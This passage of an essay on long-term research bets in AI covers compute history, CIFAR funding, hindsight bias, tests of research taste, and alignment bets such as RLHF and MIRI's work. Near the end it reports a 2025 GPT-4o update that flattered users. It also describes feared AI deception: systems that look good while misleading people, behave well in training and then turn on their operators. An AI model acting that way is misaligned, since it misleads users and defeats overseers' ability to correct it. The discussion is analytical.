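Combining the later methods with the extra images left 24 errors. Training on slightly shifted copies of the images was the most useful single change, cutting the errors from 72 to 43. Training the original network for longer made little difference. More computing helped only when Karpathy used it for something else, such as processing more images, but he thought further large gains would need a bigger network.

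LeCun could have run the improved version in under two weeks in 1989, so he was limited partly by not knowing later methods. But Karpathy already knew which methods had worked since then, and finding them in 1989 would have taken many failed experiments. At three days each, 100 runs would have taken most of a year, compared with two and a half hours on the laptop. Faster computers therefore helped researchers find the later methods.

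### Whether backpropagation could have worked in the 1960s

Forum participants disagreed about whether computers could have supported backpropagation 20 years before its revival. One cited TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro of IBM developed in the early 1990s. It learned by playing against itself, and its training took about 2 × 10¹³ operations. The participant assumed that $1 bought one million operations a second in 1970, and concluded that $10,000 of hardware could have trained TD-Gammon in about a day. At that price, however, $10,000 would have bought 10 billion operations a second, enough to finish the training in about 33 minutes.

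The assumed price is also far too low. McCallum's *CPU Price Performance 1944-2003* lists the CDC 6600, a 1964 supercomputer, at $1 million and 480,000 arithmetic operations a second on a standard test, or about $2 million for each million operations a second. The CDC 7600 of 1969 ran 2 million operations a second on the same test. The table uses these speeds. The figure for LeCun's network counts the multiplications and additions for each image and triples them to allow for the backward pass.

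| Training run | Operations, roughly | CDC 6600 (1964) | CDC 7600 (1969) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-input parity, 1986 | 7 million | 15 seconds | 4 seconds |
| LeCun's digit network, 1989 | 6 × 10¹⁰ | 1.5 days | 9 hours |
| TD-Gammon, early 1990s | 2 × 10¹³ | 16 months | 4 months |
| AlexNet, 2012 | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 33,000 years | 8,000 years |

Good programmers might have done better. *Computer History*, a hobbyist's page, lists the 6600 at 1 million operations a second and the 7600 at 10 million. Those speeds would cut the times by factors of about two and five, respectively.

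Most users rented computer time in this period, according to *Cost/performance analysis of 1944-1967 computers* (2016). Several machines on McCallum's list are priced at 36 months' rent. If the 6600's $1 million price was set the same way, it rented for about $28,000 a month. At that rate, LeCun's digit network would have cost about $1,500 to train and TD-Gammon about $440,000. The $1 million price is suspiciously round, but even if training had cost several times more, Rosenblatt's naval grants could have paid for the digit network. TD-Gammon would have needed a funder like ARPA.

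Someone who had the algorithm in 1964 could therefore have answered the parity challenge in seconds, and could have trained a digit reader 25 years before LeCun once somebody had scanned and labeled about 7,000 digits. Training a network on photographs would have taken a $1 million computer 33,000 years. Cutting that to one year takes 15 doublings in computer speed, so even a funder willing to run such an expensive machine for a whole year would have had to wait until about 1994. The long delay before backpropagation was mainly a failure to find or use the method, whereas the later delay before AlexNet was due much more to limited computing and data.

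A computer engineer in the debate gave a good commercial reason for neglecting networks. A small conventional program can apply the same few instructions to a lot of data, whereas a network has to fetch every weight to produce an answer. That made networks a poor product for the computers of 1970, but it does not explain why nobody ran a small experiment. The first participant also proposed special circuits that would update 10,000 weights 10,000 times a second, enough to train TD-Gammon in about two days. The engineer thought such hardware would have been unavoidably expensive.

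### When "it needs more compute" is a fair excuse

The explanation that a failed method needed a larger computer is useful only if it leads to a prediction that could turn out wrong.

In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser, doubted that existing ideas would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. He also observed that if computers were merely too slow, a patient researcher could still get the result by letting the program run longer. By Moravec's own figures, fully processing a million-pixel image should have taken 160,000 seconds, or nearly two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so he should have been able to demonstrate his brute-force solution to vision.

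The challenge was fair, because in 1976 nobody knew what program to run. By 1998 Moravec could partly meet it by citing programs that took about an hour on a 10-MIPS computer to find three-dimensional objects in clutter. He concluded that a 10,000-MIPS machine would be fast enough for practical use. McCarthy's test is less useful for methods that have to learn first. A slow computer might recognise one photograph overnight, but it would have taken thousands of years to train AlexNet.

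For such methods, a better sign is steady improvement at sizes researchers can already run. The rate of improvement also matters. In the Baidu group's translation experiments, halving the error took about 225 times as much data. Processing that much data takes almost eight doublings of computing, or 16 years at a constant budget. A supporter who has measured such a curve can give a date by which the method should work. If the method has the promised computing by then and still fails, the supporter can no longer blame a lack of computing.

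Search programs also improve with faster computers, but Lighthill's combinatorial explosion makes the wait much longer. With ten choices at each step, looking one step further requires almost seven more years of hardware progress. Deep Blue looked about 14 half-moves ahead on average, which was enough for chess. Solving a problem that needs 30 steps would require another century of progress unless someone found a way to ignore most of the choices.

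Supporters also need to compare their method with its rivals at several sizes, because faster computers help the rivals too. In the 1990s, testing neural networks and support vector machines on growing collections of photographs would have been more informative than their tie on MNIST, even if the error rates had been high.

A supporter who says an idea is early should state how much more it needs and keep to that figure. Lenat set the figure at a million axioms, reached it and then asked for more, which made his excuse much weaker. Moravec also raised his estimate, but he published the calculation, so readers could see what had changed and how many years it added.

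These signs can still mislead. A critic who read the 2010 experiments by Erhan and colleagues could have concluded that deep networks without pretraining were a dead end, but Cireşan and colleagues trained one with five hidden layers to a record score in the same year. A flat curve is therefore weaker evidence against a method than a steadily rising curve is for it, because researchers may just be training the method badly. Even a good curve doesn't always justify asking for more compute, because the limit may be the data or the training method, as the RoboJEPA group concluded about its own models.

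## Who paid for unfashionable directions

Somebody has to pay for the first experiments before a funder can look for steady improvement. For neural networks in the early 2000s, some of that money came from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a non-profit that brings together researchers from different fields and countries to work on long-term questions.

### CIFAR's neural computation programme

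Hinton was a CIFAR fellow from 1987 to 1998, and in December 2003 he organised a workshop in Vancouver for the institute. Mel Silverman, a physician who advised CIFAR on which programmes to fund, met about 15 of the researchers there around that time. He later recalled that the others went quiet when Hinton spoke, and that they were willing to risk their reputations.

CIFAR gave Hinton $10,000 in 2003 to write a proposal, and the next year it approved a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception, which he led for ten years. According to Sandusky (2024), in *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*, the proposal was to find out how the brain learns and interprets what it sees, and to build machines that learn in similar ways. Early members included Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, along with neuroscientists, physicists and psychologists.

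The programme mostly paid for people to meet. Hinton's *Curriculum Vitae* (2015) lists 17 workshops between July 2004 and April 2012. Nine were in Vancouver in December, when many machine-learning researchers were usually in the area for the NIPS conference. Topics ranged from inhibitory nerve cells to machine learning on graphics chips, which had its own workshop in May 2011, more than a year before AlexNet. A five-day summer school in Toronto also began in 2005, with 28 students.

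Published figures for the programme's cost range from C$1 million to C$10 million a year. Hinton lists $2.5 million for five years in 2004 and again in 2009, or $500,000 a year. These sums are presumably in Canadian dollars, since he labels several of his American grants from the Toronto years as US dollars. The C$10 million figure is not credible. ISED's *Grants and Contributions*, a register kept by Canada's innovation ministry, shows a federal grant to the whole institute of C$25 million for April 2007 to August 2011, which is less than C$6 million a year. The C$1 million figure is twice Hinton's, though it might include staff and other costs that CIFAR paid directly. Hinton's figure also fits CIFAR's later practice. *Canadian Institute for Advanced Research*, a website's notes on a call for proposals, gives C$2.3 million to C$3.8 million for five years, based on 15 to 25 researchers at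 C$30,000 a year each.

CIFAR's page for the programme, now called *Learning in Machines & Brains*, lists renewals in 2008, 2014, 2019 and 2025. The 2008 renewal was the hardest to justify on results, because deep belief nets had only a narrow win on handwritten digits, and the speech and ImageNet results were still to come.

An outside panel reviews each programme, CIFAR's Research Council makes a recommendation, and the board decides. *CIFAR renews programs in AI, child development and quantum materials* (Do, 2025) lists four criteria: whether a programme still needs CIFAR's support, has used CIFAR's collaborative model, has a plan for wider impact and fits with the other programmes. The panels presumably judge the science too, but the list doesn't include whether the central idea has proved right. The criteria may have been different in 2008.

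### What CIFAR changed

CIFAR's *Our Story* credits the programme with "kickstarting the revolution in artificial intelligence", but CIFAR's accounts of its own history are not always reliable. CIFAR's *It's only impossible until it's not* places Hinton in the first cohort of a programme launched in 1983. Hinton was working in Pittsburgh that year and joined in 1987.

Participants also give CIFAR credit. In their 2015 review, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton wrote that a group brought together by CIFAR had revived interest in deep networks around 2006. All three had belonged to that group, and Schmidhuber complained the same year that they mostly cited one another. Hinton told CIFAR that he moved to Toronto in 1987 "partly because CIFAR offered me a fellowship". Onstad (2018) adds in *Mr. Robot* that Hinton disliked the Reagan government's foreign policy and the military funding of American AI research.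 In 2019, Hinton made the stronger claim that he would never have moved to Canada without CIFAR, but he said this after Ontario had cancelled a promised C$4 million a year for the institute.

When CIFAR's programme began, Hinton's list of grants already included $121,000 a year from Canada's national science and engineering council and $200,000 a year for a government research chair. CIFAR's $500,000 had to cover the whole network of researchers. These figures contradict the claim, which people sometimes make, that CIFAR was almost the only organisation that would fund neural networks in 2004.

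ISED (2022) found the same division of labour when it evaluated CIFAR's programmes for 2016 to 2021. CIFAR mainly paid to bring researchers together, while the national research councils paid for salaries and equipment. In a survey of CIFAR researchers, 24 per cent said their work would not have happened without the institute, and about six in ten said it might have happened but would have suffered. These respondents had received the money, and only 30 per cent of those invited took part in the wider survey. Their answers also describe a later period, so they are weak evidence about 2004.

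Several things that made the 2012 result possible did not depend on CIFAR. Li built ImageNet at Princeton and Stanford, Nvidia developed CUDA for its own reasons, and by 2010 Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland had trained deep networks on a graphics card without pretraining. Even without CIFAR, someone would probably have won an important image contest with a deep network within a few years.

CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs named after CIFAR, came out of Hinton's group in 2009. Krizhevsky used it to test the rectified units that made a network as large as AlexNet practical. CIFAR's meetings also kept a scattered group in touch at a time when, as Ilya Sutskever told Onstad, the students in Hinton's laboratory felt like outsiders. CIFAR plausibly made AlexNet happen sooner and made it more likely to come from Toronto, but the record doesn't support a more precise estimate.

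### Other sources of patience

The US Office of Naval Research supported Rosenblatt from the late 1950s with grants that were small by ARPA's standards. At the Navy's public demonstration in 1958, a simulated perceptron learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The same office returned to neural networks in 1986 with a two-year grant of $394,843 to Hinton and the psychologist James McClelland. Prices had more than tripled since the mid-1960s, so the new grant was probably not much more generous than Rosenblatt's.

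In 1982 the private System Development Foundation gave Hinton $462,011 over three years to study networks of "neuron-like processors", four years before he and his colleagues published their backpropagation results. The grant was about a nine-hundredth of the cost of Japan's Fifth Generation project, which began the same year.

Schmidhuber's group relied on ordinary public grants for particular projects. The German Research Foundation paid for work on the 1997 LSTM paper, and the Swiss National Science Foundation supported Felix Gers's work on the forget gate. A Swiss innovation programme supported the record-setting digit networks of 2010 through a project on filling in forms. None of these funders had to promise decades of support. Schmidhuber's salaried position at a Lugano institute, which an Italian businessman had founded in 1988, provided the continuity, much as Hinton's salaried professorship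 did in Toronto.

DeepMind's founders went to private investors in 2010 with the goal of building general AI and no product. Peter Thiel's venture fund reportedly supplied £1.4 million of the first £2 million. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million, soon after the company had shown a network learning to play Atari games. The early investors needed only a buyer who thought DeepMind might build general AI, so they made their profit before anyone knew whether it could.

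OpenAI began as a non-profit, so its donors had no shares to sell. The $1 billion in Onstad's description of it, "Elon Musk's $1-billion AI non-profit", was a pledge. By OpenAI's later account, donors gave about $130 million, less than $45 million of it from Musk, who left the board in 2018. In 2019 OpenAI created a company that could take investment and raised $1 billion from Microsoft. By then OpenAI had results from GPT-2, but not yet a good account of how performance would improve with scale.

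| Funder | Recipient | Commitment | Evidence at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Naval Research, late 1950s | Rosenblatt | Small grants over several years | Simple demonstrations on a computer |
| System Development Foundation, 1982 | Hinton | $462,011 for three years | No widely known way to train hidden units |
| German Research Foundation, 1990s | Schmidhuber's group | Project grant | A proof of why ordinary recurrent networks fail |
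| CIFAR, 2004 | Hinton's network of researchers | C$2.5 million for five years, renewable | Cheque readers and near-ties on digits |
| Private investors, from 2010 | DeepMind | About £2 million at first | The founders' earlier research |
| Donors, from 2015 | OpenAI | About $130 million | ImageNet, speech recognition and Atari games |

### How to fund a bet that nobody can test

CIFAR and the private backers mainly chose people rather than projects, which is a clear advantage when the method is likely to change. OpenAI's donors could let its researchers drop Universe and put more effort into language models, whereas a grant for Universe alone would have ended in disappointment. CIFAR's programme also moved from deep belief nets to networks that needed no pretraining, without needing a new proposal.

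The disadvantage is that a person's record may not carry over to the next idea. After his success with AlexNet, Hinton worked on capsule networks at Google. Onstad reported that the tech world greeted them "giddily" and quoted an academic who had been waiting for Hinton's next great leap. Capsules have not replaced standard image networks, though they may still be premature, given Hooker's point about unsuitable chips. A researcher's followers are not an independent check on that person's judgment either, and Hinton joked to Onstad that his students had good judgment, which "means they agreed with me."

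Small grants limit what a funder can lose, and they can be enough when the missing piece is an idea. Rosenblatt did not need ARPA's money to find backpropagation, and AlexNet needed only two graphics cards. Small grants help much less when the missing piece is compute. Training GPT-3 probably cost about as much as CIFAR spent on Hinton's programme in ten years, so no committee with CIFAR's budget could have tested the bet on scaling at that size.

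A long funding term gives researchers time to fail. CIFAR's first five-year term for Hinton's programme would have run out in 2009, three years before ImageNet settled the question, so even a five-year grant was too short without a renewal. But *CIFAR announces research program decisions for 2025-2026* (Do, 2026) reports that CIFAR renewed six programmes and ended one in its latest review, after renewing three and ending one the year before. If that renewal rate, nine out of 11, is typical, a programme has about a 45 per cent chance of surviving four reviews, as Hinton's has. Closure doesn't mean that the idea failed. CIFAR decided in March 2025 to end its quantum information science programme after more than 20 years, and a year later two CIFAR researchers won the Turing Award for pioneering work in that field.

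CIFAR can accept such risks because it supports many programmes at once. In 2014 its first open call for ideas drew nearly 300 letters of intent, from which it created four programmes. Spreading money helps most when the bets are independent. If 20 independent directions each have a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one will succeed is 64 per cent. If all 20 depend on the same doubtful assumption, that chance may be little better than 5 per cent. Symbolic AI programmes of the 1980s had this weakness because many of their projects assumed that people could write down enough rules.

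None of these rules would have excluded Cyc. Lenat was a respected researcher with a loyal team, a very ambitious goal and a willingness to risk his career, much like the group that impressed Silverman. By Liu's count, Cyc cost roughly ten times as much a year as Hinton's programme. Hinton's programme is still only half settled, because after more than 20 years its members know a great deal about building machines that learn but are still trying to find out how far the brain learns in the same way.

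A stopping rule might have limited the cost of Cyc. Lenat's original plan included one, but it left him and his colleagues to decide whether the project had met it. Having outsiders decide, as CIFAR does, is an obvious improvement, but outsiders can also misjudge. A panel of leading computer scientists in 2004 might well have rejected neural networks.

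## Hindsight, survivorship and attempts to measure research taste

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. This can make a panel that rejected neural networks in 2004 look more short-sighted than it was. Survivorship bias is the error of studying only the cases that lasted long enough to become famous. Both biases make it hard to tell from stories about AI's pioneers whether they had good judgment.

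### Fischhoff's experiments

The best-known experiments on hindsight bias date from 1975. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the original paper, describes how students in Israel read a 150-word passage about an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. They then estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence stating that one of the outcomes had happened, which was false for three of the groups. The table gives the average estimates for the Gurkha war, with 20 students in each group.

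| Outcome | Students told no outcome | Students told that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons of this kind, the reported outcome seemed more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students told of a British victory rated this fact's relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those told of a Gurkha victory rated it at 4.11.

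Asking people to ignore what they knew hardly helped. Another 80 students learned an outcome and had to answer as if they hadn't. They still rated that outcome 9.2 points more likely than students who had never heard it. In a related study, people estimated how likely various events would be during President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. Weeks or months later, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened.

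The size of the effect is uncertain. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a replication database, lists two failed replications of the 1975 work and one successful one. The successful replication had 890 participants and repeated the experiment in which people try to ignore the outcome.

For a historian of AI, the greater danger is arguably that hindsight changes which developments seem relevant. Hinton's speech results and the arrival of CUDA now look like signs that neural networks were about to succeed. In 2009 they were two developments among many, and layer-by-layer pretraining probably looked more important than either. Documents from the time partly correct for this. LeCun and his co-authors published their forecast that unsupervised learning would become much more important in 2015, before anyone could know whether it was right. Li's memory of wondering whether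 she had lost her bet comes from a memoir written over a decade later, but it is more believable because hindsight would have pushed her to remember being more confident.

### How many successes luck can explain

Suppose 1,000 researchers each make three independent bets, and every bet has a 20 per cent chance of success whoever makes it. The chance of winning all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, so about eight researchers will win all three by luck alone. About 96 will win exactly two, and about 512 will win none. Anyone who interviews only the eight will hear about three good decisions in a row, but won't learn how to choose bets, because the eight chose no better than the others.

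Now suppose that 100 of the 1,000 have real taste, which doubles their chance of winning each bet to 40 per cent. About six of them will win all three bets (100 × 0.4³ = 6.4), as will about seven of the other 900 (900 × 0.2³ = 7.2). A perfect record therefore raises the probability that a researcher has taste from 10 to 47 per cent. This helps a funder less than the increase suggests, because the researcher's next bet has about a 29 per cent chance of success, compared with 22 per cent for a researcher picked at random.

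Real bets are also rarely independent. Someone who backed neural networks in the 1990s was later right about speech, photographs and translation, but this is closer to one correct bet than three. If each researcher's three bets all depend on one assumption with a 20 per cent chance of being true, about 200 of the 1,000 researchers will be right three times. The repeated successes credited to advocates of scaling should be given less weight for the same reason.

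Survivorship bias can also make a pioneer's personality look like the cause of success. Accounts of Hinton's career usually mention his persistence through decades of doubt, but Lenat was just as persistent. Finding out whether persistence helps would require counting the persistent researchers who failed, and few of them wrote memoirs or gave interviews.

### Who writes the history

Olazaran argued that the winning side of a scientific dispute rewrites its official history so that the result seems to follow from the evidence alone, and that this happened after the perceptron controversy. Doubts that reasonable people held at the time then look like mistakes, and the history omits the part played by money and institutions. Hindsight bias makes such a history convincing even to people with no stake in it.

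Researchers whose bets succeeded also argue over credit. Schmidhuber has complained for years that Hinton, LeCun and Bengio receive credit for work others did first. In a 2015 critique of their review article, he pointed to Alexey Ivakhnenko, who trained multilayer networks in Soviet Ukraine from 1965, and Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student who published the calculation behind backpropagation in 1970, though not for neural networks. Schmidhuber adds that his own group's networks won image-recognition contests in 2011, a year before AlexNet.

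He has an obvious stake, but anyone can check these dates, and they change the history of the bet. Ivakhnenko's method built a network one layer at a time from units that computed simple polynomials. So a partial solution already existed elsewhere when Widrow and Rosen gave up on multilayer networks.

Being first with an idea is also different from having good taste. A researcher can publish an idea and move on without betting on it, while another recognises its value and works on it for 20 years. Disputes over credit are mostly about who invented an idea, so settling them would not show who had judged its value well.

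### What a fair sample of bets would contain

A fair sample would start from a list made before the results were known, such as every proposal one funder received in a given year, including rejected ones. For each bet, researchers would record what the backers claimed, how likely they thought success was, a deadline, and what would count as failure. They would then follow every bet to its deadline and treat bets that share an assumption as related.

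The familiar cases fail the first condition. People write about neural networks, LSTM and mixture of experts because they eventually worked. Cyc and the Fifth Generation project failed, but people still remember them, partly because they were large and expensive. A design from 1991 that two people worked on for five years and then dropped would leave almost no trace.

Ke, Ferrara and colleagues came closer to a fair sample in *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science* (2015), which covered about 22 million papers from many fields. They scored each paper for late recognition by drawing a straight line from its citations in its first year to its citations in its best year. For each year in between, they divided the gap between the line and the actual number of citations by that number (or by 1 if there were none), then added up the results. A paper with no citations until ten years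 after its first, when it gets ten, scores 1 + 2 + … + 9 = 45. A paper whose citations rise by the same number every year scores zero.

The scores formed a continuous range with no clear boundary between ordinary papers and neglected ones, so late recognition is not a rare anomaly. One of the highest scores went to Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on principal component analysis, a method of summarising data now routine in machine learning. Ke and colleagues began with whole databases, so they did not depend on famous examples. However, citations measure attention rather than correctness, so a paper that nobody has cited scores zero whether it is mistaken or decades early.

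### Predicting which of two ideas works better

A more direct approach is to ask people for predictions and check them. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of methods from conference papers, such as two ways of tricking a language model into ignoring its safety rules. The task was to read a description of each method and predict which did better on most of the source paper's benchmarks.

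Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers who work on language processing, five for each of five topics. The majority vote of the five was right on 22 of 45 pairs, or 48.9 per cent, which is no better than chance. Counting only the most accurate researcher in each topic raised the score to 60 per cent. But Wen and colleagues picked those researchers by their scores on the same 45 pairs, and this kind of selection can make lucky guessers look skilled.

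The researchers did not agree with each other much either. Individual answers matched the majority 75.1 per cent of the time, but each person's own vote counts towards the majority, so five people tossing coins would match it about 69 per cent of the time.

An AI system did better, getting 29 of the 45 pairs right (64.4 per cent) and 77 per cent of the full test set of 1,585. It combined a search of older papers with a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the results of 6,000 earlier pairs. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored close to 50 per cent. The group also checked whether the system relied on shortcuts. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas did not make the system favour them, though it was somewhat less accurate when the simpler or less specialised idea won. The system gives no reasons for its choices, and versions trained to write out their reasoning first scored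 only 48 per cent.

The comparison with people is weaker than it looks. It covered 45 pairs, so the margin of error is about 15 points either way. The researchers spent only about nine minutes on each pair and could not run small experiments, which they would do in their own work. Both ideas in every pair had already done well enough for someone to include them in a published comparison.

Wen and colleagues avoided that last problem in a smaller test. An earlier study had collected 35 unpublished ideas for prompting language models, about half of them from an AI system, and paid researchers to carry out every one, at an average of 103 hours each. Because nobody dropped the unpromising ideas, this is close to a fair sample. Wen and colleagues' prediction system was right about 21 of the 33 ideas that did not tie with a standard method. Coin tosses would do at least that well about one time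 in 12, so the result is encouraging but far from conclusive.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models fine-tuned on public leaderboard results can match or beat leading models at a similar task. Models can apparently learn the skill from past outcomes, at least when those outcomes are benchmark scores.

### Choosing experiments efficiently

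Researchers usually learn as they go, and Jaffe and Sherburn built TasteVal to measure how efficiently they learn. The person or model being tested describes experiments in words, and a fixed AI coding agent carries them out, so programming ability should matter little. The main result is a compute multiplier. If the best expert needs 40 hours of GPU time to reach a certain score and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2.

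The 24 experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each of the eight tasks, and the best attempt set the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The models' final scores, regardless of how much computing they used, improved much more slowly and did not accelerate, so the recent gain is mainly in how quickly models reach a good result.

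An AI classifier sorted 540 of the models' final submissions by originality and found none with a component that was new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions had one either, and 72 per cent of them combined published methods largely unchanged. LSTM's memory cell was a new component in 1997, so the test cannot show who would have backed an idea like that.

Every task also came with a reliable score, which researchers choosing a long-term direction do not have. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and an older model's also fell by more than half. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the size of the drop.

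*TastyBench* separates strategic taste, which is choosing what problem to work on, from tactical taste, which is choosing how to approach it. TasteVal measures tactical taste. Some evidence from political science suggests that strategic taste is harder for AI systems. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

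### Choosing between safety proposals

Many proposals in AI safety have no benchmark result to predict. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) instead used the preferences of experienced researchers as the correct answers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores.

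At first, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched other researchers' preferences only 53 per cent of the time. Agreement rose to 68 per cent for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after the discussion. The final test has 92 pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with that researcher on these pairs 77 per cent of the time.

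The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers on 60 per cent of pairs. The others were close to chance, even Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. Some models changed their answers when the two proposals swapped places. Most also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it.

The recorded discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 23 per cent of cases they had different expectations about the facts, such as how widely a technique would work. In 21 per cent they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently, and in 17 per cent one of them had misread the proposal. They had about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion, which may explain some of the misreading.

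Nobody carried out the proposals, so a high score on TASTE shows agreement with ten researchers, which may not be good judgment. A similar test built from the views of leading computer vision researchers in 2008 would have marked deep networks as the worse choice, and a model that shared their views would have scored perfectly. *IdeaTaste* gives models the literature up to 2025 and compares their proposals with what researchers published in 2026, so someone who proposed an idea ten years ahead of its time would also score badly. Models matched the broad directions of the published work but fell well short on specific methods.

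### Why short tests say little about decades

Predicting results accurately one year ahead can even favor the wrong approach over ten years. Someone who perfectly predicted the ImageNet results of 2010 and 2011 would have chosen support vector machines both times. Nobody has shown that people or models that do well on Wen and colleagues' pairs, or on TasteVal, also choose better long-term directions.

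Testing that on individuals would take too long. Suppose again that taste raises the chance of success from 20 to 40 per cent. A test with the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm would need about 35 independent bets to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A researcher can run 35 small experiments in a week, but making 35 ten-year bets one after another would take 350 years.

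Pooling many researchers' bets would be faster, but it would measure the group's taste rather than any one member's. Carlsmith's idea of testing a model trained only on older data would avoid the wait for results. But most long bets with known results are famous successes, so a system could score well on such a test by predicting that every idea will work.

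## Whether alignment bets meet tests as decisive

A test is decisive if it meets four conditions: both sides accept what the result means, someone can afford to run it, nobody suffers irreparable harm if the method fails, and others can repeat it. The 2012 ImageNet contest, which AlexNet won, met all four because the contest was neutral, training was cheap, failure would only have meant mislabelled photographs, and the code was public.

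Alignment researchers can often meet the same conditions when a claim is about today's models. Claims about systems whose work people cannot evaluate are much harder to test, and large alignment bets tend to include both kinds of claims.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs from a model. A second network learns to predict which output they will prefer, and its scores become the reward. If it gives outputs A and B the scores r_A and r_B, it predicts that a person will prefer A with probability

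P(A) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)).

Scores of 2 and 1 give a probability of 0.73. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made, and the main model then learns to produce outputs that score highly.

Paul Christiano worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. Most machine-learning researchers he had talked to before then thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human evaluations, he recalls in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). The first experiments, on simulated robots and Atari games, answered much of that objection. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that 5,000 human judgments took about five hours, which would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage.

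RLHF took longer to work on language. In mid-2017 Christiano and Alec Radford built a prototype with an LSTM, but it did not look promising enough to scale up. OpenAI finished its first RLHF project with language models in 2019, alongside GPT-2, and a later team put the method into products. This alignment bet therefore probably had to wait for better pretrained models, as reinforcement learning for reasoning did.

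By the time ChatGPT appeared in 2022, few people doubted that training a language model on human judgments (RLHF) could make it behave better. It is less clear how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's success. A commenter on Christiano's essay gave it most of the credit, and compared ChatGPT's effect to that of about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities research. Christiano replied that training on good sample conversations would have worked about as well, and that the chat format and easy access mattered more. A laboratory could settle the technical part of this dispute by training copies of the same base model each way and comparing the results.

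Christiano expected simple RLHF to cause problems in much stronger systems. People find it hard to judge the consequences of an action, so a model may learn to do things that only look good. A system might also behave well in training and later turn on its operators too quickly for them to react. He considers it a completely open empirical question whether training would produce such a system despite simple countermeasures. He thinks the existing arguments make the danger plausible but don't justify a probability of 90 per cent rather than 50.

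Releasing a product exposes some failures. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had started to flatter users excessively, although its results on the company's main pre-release tests had looked good. OpenAI traced the problem partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The mistake was easy to notice and reverse, and the company learned that its tests could miss this kind of problem. Users would not have complained in the same way about a model that misled them successfully.

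### MIRI's agent foundations programme

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, took a more theoretical approach from 2013. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a MIRI paper, proposed six areas where foundational research could make it easier to build reliably aligned superintelligent systems. One problem MIRI worked on was logical uncertainty, or how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computation to check. Someone who has not calculated a distant digit of π might reasonably give a 10 per cent chance that it is a 7. Standard probability theory does not allow this, because it assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of their beliefs.

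In 2016 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy tried to find out whether MIRI's research programme was working. It asked eight academics and four technical advisers to review recent results that MIRI had chosen, and one staff member spent about 100 hours studying the agenda. Most of the reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output with what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, but gave $500,000.

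MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably not be impressed, whether or not it had made substantial progress, because they had too little time to discuss the ideas. If that was right, their lukewarm response was weak evidence. Open Philanthropy was even less sure of its judgment that the agenda had little potential to reduce risks from AI. Among the advisers, Christiano had thought about the subject the longest and tended to be the most optimistic. A year later, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017*, a very positive review from one outstanding machine-learning researcher helped persuade it to increase MIRI's funding. The review was of "logical induction", a result on logical uncertainty that MIRI had presented in 2016 but not yet written up.

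MIRI later gave up on two programmes for different reasons. In 2017 it began a separate, mostly unpublished effort to find new foundations for AI that did not depend on today's machine learning. Nate Soares, then its executive director, wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that this effort had "largely failed". He did not know whether the team had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was flawed.

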